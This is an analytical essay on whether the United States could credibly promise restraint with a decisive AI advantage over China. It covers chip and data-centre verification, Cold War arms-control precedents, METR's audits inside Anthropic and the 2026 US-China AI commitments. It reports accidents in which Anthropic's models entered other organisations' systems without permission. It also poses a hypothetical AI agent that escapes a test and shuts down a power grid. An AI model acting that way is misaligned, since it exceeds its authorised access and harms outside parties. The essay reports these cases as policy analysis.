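After three years, the project is near or below the smallest size that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to detect. After four, it fits into 55 servers. If AI doubled the pace of these improvements, the project would shrink to that size in two years.

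By then the result would match only today's best models, which don't give anyone a decisive advantage. A system that did give one might take a thousand times as much computing to train. Training it today would require 35 million chips and 75 gigawatts, which nobody could hide. But after six years of the same progress, training it would require only about 48,000 chips.

Baker and colleagues conclude that checks probably can't prevent violations indefinitely. They see checks as a way to ensure governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. States could gain more time by restricting chip production and perhaps large experiments with algorithms, but this would be costly. A leader's promise should therefore include a plan for when violations could be hidden in an office building.

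### Openness and secrecy

A good inspection would show one country that the other was obeying the rules without revealing either country's most important secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a scheme suitable for protecting traffic statistics might be useless for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

Even a list of data centres is sensitive, because a rival could use it to choose targets for sabotage. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite a similar risk. But each had submarines at sea that could retaliate if the other attacked those bases. A country that lost its main data centres might have no equivalent reserve of computing power. Listing the largest sites would add less risk, because satellites can already find them.

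Checking the work inside the data centres is even more valuable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with several possible agreements. It makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that its conclusions are more robust, according to a summary by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the study. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

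Protecting secrets during inspections seems more achievable for models than for ideas. The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte or more, so a thousand pass-or-fail answers would reveal almost nothing about them. A research idea worth months of progress, however, might fit into one sentence. Automatic tests could keep such ideas from inspectors, but human inspectors can follow up on surprises, which a fixed test can't. As they get more freedom to look around and question staff, they are also likely to learn more that would help their own country catch up.

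An inspection could also frighten the rival. If Chinese inspectors found that the United States was complying but much further ahead than expected, China might have more reason to attack before the lead grew.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how inspections work in practice comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR had much easier conditions at Anthropic than a Chinese inspector would face, because Anthropic was willing to be inspected and METR had no reason to steal its secrets.

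In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed, but partly because of evidence from outside the company's report. It found the report's own evidence inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a no.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an October review of the risk that Anthropic's models might act against their users' or developers' wishes. It relies only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. The internal report included examples missing from the public version, and these made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

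METR got much closer in its next project, with what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) called "employee-like access". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time evaluators, who interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and accepted no payment. They saw data on computing, staff numbers and the performance of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself.

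Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't have surprised them. Someone who saw only the public models might have missed the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

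The public could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and reveal that there were redactions, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

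The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report also differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

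These results suggest that a limit on how far AI may speed up AI research would be very hard to enforce. Suppose a treaty allowed a laboratory to improve its models at up to 1.5 times the old rate. METR's estimates from benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the assumptions, so the same laboratory could look compliant or far over the limit. Even Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

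A Chinese inspector would also want to see the evidence that Anthropic removed, but that evidence could help Chinese laboratories, among other developers. A team that both governments trusted could examine the evidence and report only its conclusions. METR's right to reveal that a company had withheld something would be worth copying, since China would at least know when a conclusion rested on hidden evidence. China would still have to accept that conclusion without seeing the evidence, though, and it would probably prefer a judge other than an American nonprofit.

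A hostile or dishonest host would be harder still to check. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR warned that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. METR's access has improved a great deal since then, but it still covers only the known work of a company that invited it in. To rule out an unknown project at another laboratory or in the Pentagon, China would need to count chips, watch data centres and rely on its spies.

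## How earlier commitments to restraint held or failed

Inspectors can tell a rival what the leader is doing now, but the rival also has to judge whether the leader will still be keeping its promise in ten years. To do that, it can look at how well powerful states have kept similar promises.

### The atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. It offered to hand them to an international agency, on terms the Soviet Union rejected, and kept building more during the negotiations. It never used them against the Soviet Union, although it had made no promise not to.

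The offer began as a report that J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts wrote for the State Department in March 1946. As *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan, a United Nations agency would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread its plants over several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel. This was a flaw in the plan, because such fuel could be turned into a bomb, which the experts had thought impossible.

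Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher by demanding swift punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would give up its bombs only in later stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after learning what the Soviet Union had and before giving up much. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking to see both.

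Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months, and talks on checking compliance would follow. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

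Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the Soviet Union would have seen inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States as a threat to its existence. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that even a halt in American bomb production wouldn't persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection. His conclusion is discouraging for a leading AI power that hopes a pause will persuade its rival to negotiate, though it is one aide's reading of one conversation.

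The United States refrained from a preventive attack, although some powerful Americans wanted one. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini urged the country to rethink what counted as aggression, so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this. President Truman never adopted the idea, and later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1950 the head of the Air Force dismissed the commandant of its war college for publicly recommending preventive war.

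Truman had practical as well as principled reasons to hold back. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists nine American bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In 1949 an American military study estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and might make the population more willing to fight. Planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy paper from 1950, says that a heavy first blow might give the United States the prospect of superiority in "a war of long duration". That advantage was large but not decisive, so Truman's choice is weak evidence of what a president would do if he could win almost immediately.

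The monopoly also ended sooner than most officials expected. In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and they were off by only about a year. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use what it had. The Soviet test of August 1949 came far earlier than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. A leading power that overestimates its advantage will also overestimate what it would lose by sharing control.

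### Germ weapons and a secret programme

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. These weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so if they became accepted, poor countries would have a way to threaten rich ones. Nixon didn't wait for a treaty, because the decision made sense whatever the Soviet Union did.

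The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons for every member but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed, and soon afterwards expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western scientists argued about the explanation for years. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

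Dodge and Hochberg argue that arms control stops the honest side from learning about a weapon while the side that cheats learns more. This happened with biological weapons, as Soviet scientists spent nearly two decades on offensive work that the Americans had dropped. The United States could tolerate this because its safety didn't depend on having such weapons. A leading AI power that gave up the most powerful AI might not be able to tolerate a rival that kept developing it.

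Nixon's promise was genuine, but it did not convince Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, who later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind when he toured American sites in December 1991, 22 years after Nixon's announcement.

### Thirty years without a missile shield

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was meant to preserve each side's ability to retaliate, as are many proposed limits on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to defend at most two areas each, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors per area. Each could overwhelm the other's defenses by adding warheads, and both wanted to avoid paying for a race between warheads and interceptors. The United States closed its only site in 1976, months after the site became fully operational.

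Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The treaty also restricted the large radars that a nationwide missile defence would need, because they took years to build and were easy to see from space. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, which never went into service. An AI agreement could similarly focus on whichever part of a forbidden project takes longest to build.

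In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because he wanted a defence against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. In 2018, however, he unveiled several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo, and presented them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. He may have wanted an excuse for weapons he would have built anyway.

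The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, a long time for a promise between enemies. But it lasted while a missile shield looked impractical, and the United States withdrew once a limited one looked useful. Similarly, a promise to forgo an AI system might be most likely to be broken just after engineers learn how to build it.

### Offers without a treaty

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships and attack submarines. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev the month before, and Bush feared the Soviet Union would lose control of thousands of small warheads. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. By comparison, the two countries had spent nine years negotiating START, the treaty on long-range weapons they signed that July.

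Nobody inspected the results of Bush's 1991 announcement. *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), from the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, gives a stockpile of 21,392 in 1990 and 19,008 at the end of September 1991. The stockpile was already shrinking when Bush spoke, three days before the second count. It fell to about 13,700 over the following year. These figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so a warhead could leave the count and still exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* attributes most of the long-term reduction to the presidencies of Bush and his son.

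Russia also made cuts but did not complete them. By 2004 American officials were complaining that it had not finished removing short-range warheads from its ground forces, and they had no right to inspect. The quick, informal cuts helped in an emergency, but they left each side unsure about the other's weapons for decades.

The United States made a smaller offer in April 2022, when it promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites and left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. The United States depends heavily on satellites, so it had much to gain from a ban. It gave up only the tests and kept missiles that could destroy a satellite, as it had done in 2008. Anyone with good radar would notice a violation, but only after the satellite had been destroyed. That December, 155 countries backed a UN resolution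 against such tests, but Russia and China voted no. The United States had kept its pledge through 2025, though a president could drop it without anyone's approval.

In all these cases the armed forces could manage without what they gave up. The cases show that a leading power may limit itself when a weapon is unreliable, risky to keep or more useful to others. That is weak evidence that it would forgo the means to defeat everyone. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little more security once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful.

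### Promises to weaker states

A promise of restraint in use would protect weaker states, and the United States has made several promises to them before. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium, and let inspectors monitor its sites closely. In return, the United States and other powers lifted sanctions.

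The 2015 Iran nuclear deal prevented any country from using its veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If a party to the deal reported a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia therefore could not use its veto to protect Iran, whereas under Gromyko's plan the Soviet Union could have used its veto to protect itself.

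The Iran nuclear deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions could punish only Iran. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran could not impose a comparable penalty on the United States. It began to exceed the limits in July 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, compared with the agreed limit of 3.67 per cent. The United States tried to trigger the UN sanctions in 2020, but most of the Security Council refused because the United States had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany succeeded in 2025, a few months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. An automatic penalty would reassure a weaker rival only if it also applied to the stronger side.

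A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if the target believes that complying will spare it. The political scientist Reid Pauly uses the Iranian negotiations to study this problem, and the Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) describes his work.

Libya is an even closer comparison. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) recount in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received American assurances against regime change before he dismantled his nuclear programme. Eight years later, under a different president, the United States joined a military campaign against his government. The campaign took place during an uprising and was meant to protect civilians, and Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States "arguably" broke its word. A government deciding whether to trust such a promise may not care that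 the aim was to protect civilians.

President Kennedy's 1962 promise not to invade Cuba, which he gave to help end the missile crisis, held better. No president broke it while the Soviet Union existed, although American agents continued to plot against Fidel Castro. Unlike Libya, which had given up its main source of leverage, Cuba had a nuclear power protecting it.

In October 1950 American forces crossed into North Korea. According to research that Cebul and colleagues cite, the crossing convinced Mao that the United States was aggressive, and he dismissed its later promises of restraint. China entered the war that month.

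### Whether people believe assurances

Two survey experiments measured how much a state's record affects belief in its promises. Both asked Americans about other countries.

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues gave a nationally representative sample of 1,028 people a story set in 2025. In it, China says it wants peaceful relations but demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan controls. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, while others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. The researchers also varied which country was militarily stronger in the region. Respondents judged whether China would still challenge American forces if the United States gave in.

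The second experiment tested how breaking a commitment affects a state's credibility. For *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024. Each read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half were also told that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

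| Survey | What respondents learned | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China kept its earlier deal | +0.34 on a five-point scale |
| 2018 | China was the stronger power | −0.18 on a five-point scale |
| 2024 | China's build-up broke a commitment | −0.40 on a four-point scale |
| 2024 | Japan's build-up broke a commitment | −0.16 on a four-point scale |

In the first survey, a good record more than made up for the distrust that greater strength caused. It also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist China's demand, without making China's threats less believable. But the effects were small. The good record moved the average answer from slightly below the middle of the scale to almost exactly the middle, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in answers. Being stronger in one region is also much less of an advantage than being able to overpower the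 world.

Takei's design isolates the effect of a broken promise better than the 2018 survey did. In that survey, the version of China that broke its deal had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression. In Takei's study, the build-up was the same whether or not it broke a commitment. The share of respondents who would believe China's future commitments fell by 18 percentage points when they learned of the broken promise. For Japan, the fall was five points and not statistically significant.

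Respondents thus forgave an ally more readily than a rival. If other countries do the same, America's allies might not punish it much for breaking a promise to China, and Washington probably cares more about their opinion than about China's. Takei also asked about support for the policy change, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and its citizens. Only three of the eight results showed a significant loss, and China lost no more than Japan on any of these measures. Breaking a promise may therefore make a state less believable without making others much less willing to cooperate with it.

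Neither survey tested whether Chinese officials would believe an American promise. Officials may reason more carefully about the future than the public, and they have more at stake than respondents reading about an imaginary crisis. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to react in the same direction as the public, though perhaps more or less strongly.

### When the warning signs appeared

A rival with enough warning to respond doesn't need a promise to last forever. The table compares the date of the first clear public sign of trouble with the date of the breach or withdrawal.

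| Promise | First clear public sign | Breach or withdrawal | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: no biological weapons | Reports of the Sverdlovsk deaths, 1979–80 | Early 1970s | None |
| United States: limits on missile defence | A law makes a national shield official policy, 1999 | June 2002 | Three years |
| United States: sanctions relief for Iran | Senators write to Iran's leaders, March 2015 | May 2018 | Three years |
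| Iran: nuclear limits | Iran announces that it will stop observing some limits, May 2019 | July 2019 | Two months |
| United States: no regime change in Libya | President Obama calls on Gaddafi to leave, February 2011 | March 2011 | Three weeks |

The senators' letter is the most striking of these signs because it came four months before the Iran deal was reached. Forty-seven Republicans told Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel a deal "with the stroke of a pen", and the next president did cancel it. American political disputes are public enough that a foreign government can often see a formal commitment weakening years before it fails. The Soviet Union, by contrast, hid its biological weapons so well that the first strong public evidence of them came from an accident.

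The table can include only failures that came to light, and the United States has kept secrets too. In 2001, American journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The US government considered the work defensive and therefore legal, but other members of the Biological Weapons Convention had no chance to judge for themselves.

The United States gave its shortest warning in Libya, where it already had the forces it needed and the president didn't ask Congress for permission to use them. A country that already had a decisive advantage in AI would be in the same position, so its rival might get only weeks of notice, or less.

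## Testing the commitments made in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the American government and American AI companies made several public promises about AI, some jointly with China. A Chinese analyst would want to know whether these amount to a promise not to overpower another country, although nobody presented them as one. The analyst could ask whether each promise covers systems that might give a decisive advantage, what its makers would lose by breaking it, whether China could verify that it was being kept, and whether it would outlast the people who made it.

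A change in official American vocabulary makes the promises easy to misread. On September 29, President Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead. SI now means AI of every kind, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China isn't specifically about superintelligence.

### The White House accord

On the same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company should monitor what its models can do, including any risk of cyberattacks or of biological and chemical weapons, and whether they behave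 as intended. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of the company's board should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

These controls deal with AI that misbehaves. Software that found every Chinese submarine would pass all four layers as long as it did so only when told to. The companies also agreed that their models should not hack other systems in unintended ways, but this does not cover deliberate hacking by the Pentagon. The accord is a response to a series of accidents rather than to China's fears. In four of those accidents, Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

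A company that broke the accord would face little penalty beyond embarrassment. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the text "deliberately light-touch".

The outside auditors are the part of the accord most useful to a rival. METR's work at Anthropic showed how much auditors can learn and how much of it a company can keep out of the published version. But the accord has the auditors report to the company's own board, so China would learn only what the company chose to publish.

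The accord might not last long either. The companies accepted that governments may eventually turn its measures into law, but the accord set no date for this. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. By November 20 Huang was no longer Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His departure doesn't release Nvidia from the accord, but his successor never signed it.

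### The September summit

Trump and Xi met in Washington in the week before the accord. On September 24 Trump posted that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi said the same day that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries, though Xi didn't propose any.

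The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to use the new term. The difference is trivial for a dialogue, but for a treaty both countries would need to agree on what it limits.

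The incident channel could prevent a war that nobody wants. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down part of China's power grid. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked, and a prompt warning might persuade them that it hadn't. But an aggressive leader could also use the channel to pass off a real attack as an accident, so China couldn't safely believe every message.

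The channel doesn't limit what either country builds. It is also unclear which incidents a government would have to report. Public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline, but a hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement gave few details.

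### The dialogue and the Shenzhen summit

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Shenzhen summit later that month would advance it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan included no commitment to slow development.

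Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and talked about AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a session, since neither China's official account of the summit nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention one. Neither describes any exchange of testing methods.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimum guardrails would be good, but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said the same day that he wouldn't allow strong regulation to control SI. Until someone defines the guardrails, the promise binds nobody and analysts can't test it.

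Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This sounds closer to restraint in use, but in a single interview he variously described the agreement as covering "any military decisions that SI makes", "major military actions", and only the launch of a major operation. Under the last version, a general could approve an attack and leave every later decision to machines. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military AI. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments announced it.

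Even the broadest version of the agreement would do little about a decisive advantage. A president could personally order a disarming strike that AI had planned and would carry out, with a human involved throughout. The agreement might prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake, but China has most to fear from a deliberate human decision by a dominant United States.

The Pentagon's conduct is another reason for doubt. Its dispute with Anthropic began partly because the company wouldn't let its models be used to kill without human involvement. This doesn't strictly contradict Bessent's account, because a human could launch an operation in which machines then chose the targets, but it suggests that the Pentagon would read the agreement narrowly.

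Trump, Xi and President Putin also met in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. This bears more directly on decisive advantage than anything they agreed about AI, because a country leading in AI would need to defeat nuclear retaliation to gain such an advantage over China or Russia. But the statement set no limits or timetable, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

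### What the United States does meanwhile

A Chinese analyst would compare these promises with official American aims. America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, quotes Trump as saying that the United States must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Although technological dominance isn't the same as the power to subjugate China, "unchallenged" suggests a lead that no rival could close, which is the kind of lead that makes a decisive advantage last.

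Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. In the interview about military AI, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He also thought China was probably many years behind in chips.

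In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force and to put the best new models into service within 30 days of their public release. If they meet that deadline, a rival would have little time to react to a breakthrough before it was in military use.

A government that was merely afraid of falling behind would also restrict chips and buy AI for its armed forces, so these actions don't prove that the United States wants to overpower China. But the chip controls cost American companies sales, whereas the promises of 2026 required almost no sacrifice. An analyst who gives more weight to actions that require sacrifice than to words would conclude that the United States is trying to widen its lead.

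### China's statements and conduct

An American analyst could apply the same tests to China. Its leaders talk more readily about controlling AI, and they called the new dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Such statements are weak evidence of restraint, since the country that is behind gains most from rules that slow everyone down. China hasn't offered to limit its own laboratories, and a 2017 government plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

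China's clearest promise of restraint in use dates from its first nuclear test in 1964, when it said it would never use nuclear weapons first. The promise has survived every change of leader since Mao, but nobody can check it, and it doesn't cover a disarming attack with cyberweapons or drones. It has also been easy to keep, because for most of that time China had far too few warheads to disarm the United States.

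China is now building more nuclear weapons. Trump said in Shenzhen that it was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons", and American officials have accused it of resuming nuclear tests. The Pentagon estimates that China has a little over 600 warheads and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Americans may see this as a threat, but it is also what a country would do if it feared a disarming strike and didn't trust promises. If such a strike and missile defences together stopped 99 per cent of China's warheads, about ten would get through from an arsenal of 1,000, compared with about six from an arsenal of 600.

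China has also treated talks as something it can withdraw. It last met the United States for nuclear arms control talks in November 2023 and then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control, a small change that may have been an opening or simply an omission.

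The two countries don't seem to agree on who is winning. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries in July. If Chinese leaders believe China is gaining the upper hand, they have little reason to make concessions for an American promise of restraint. They might want one after an American breakthrough, but that is when it would be hardest to negotiate.

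In May, Washington and Beijing both endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability", a term from nuclear strategy. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it: Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. An analyst therefore shouldn't read the phrase as an American promise to leave China's nuclear deterrent alone.

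### Results

| Commitment | Does it cover decisive systems? | What does breaking it cost? | Can the other side check it? | Does it outlast its signatories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Only if they misbehave | Embarrassment | Only what companies publish | Doubtful without a law |
| Incident channel | No | The other side may stop sending warnings | Only if a hidden incident comes to light | Possibly, if officials keep using it |
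| AI dialogue | No | Very little | It can see whether talks take place | Doubtful, since earlier talks lapsed |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Undefined | Nothing | No | No |
| Human control of military AI | Hardly, since a human can order the attack | Some embarrassment | No | Doubtful |
| Three-way nuclear statement | It concerns deterrence but sets no limits | Some embarrassment | No | The wording has since 1985, but it binds nobody |
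| China's promise of no first use | Only nuclear first strikes | Other countries' trust | No | Yes, so far |

The commitments made in 2026 give China almost no reason to think the United States is less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. If the dialogue led the two countries to compare test results, China could better judge how close the United States was to such an advantage, but it might learn that American AI was better than it had thought.

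### Steps that could support a stronger promise

The incident channel could become more useful if the two countries also used it to announce large training runs in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, and in 1988 they agreed to notify each other before launching long-range missiles. Such notices don't limit anything by themselves, but if China found a large training run that the United States hadn't announced, it could complain of a specific breach, which it can't do under any of the current commitments.

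The dialogue could produce tests that both countries accept. Any limit on capabilities would need such tests, and so would a safety pause that ends only when models pass them. The two countries could start with tests for accident risks, such as whether an AI agent stays inside its test environment, because these would reveal little about either country's weapons. Tests of whether a model can help find submarines or break into command networks would matter far more to a rival, but both armed forces would be reluctant to share them.

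The accord lets outside auditors work inside the six companies. If a law let them report to a body that both governments trusted, they could help verify a later agreement. Nvidia's signature might help too, since any scheme to build limits into AI chips would need the company's cooperation. The Democrats won control of Congress in November and could try to turn the accord into law, though Trump could veto the bill.

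The nuclear dialogue may be the most useful, because it could deal directly with the equipment that a disarming strike would need. The three countries could discuss limits on missile interceptors, or on drones that follow submarines, without agreeing on what counts as superintelligence. They would still have to continue the talks during the next dispute over American arms for Taiwan, because China dropped the earlier talks over that issue.
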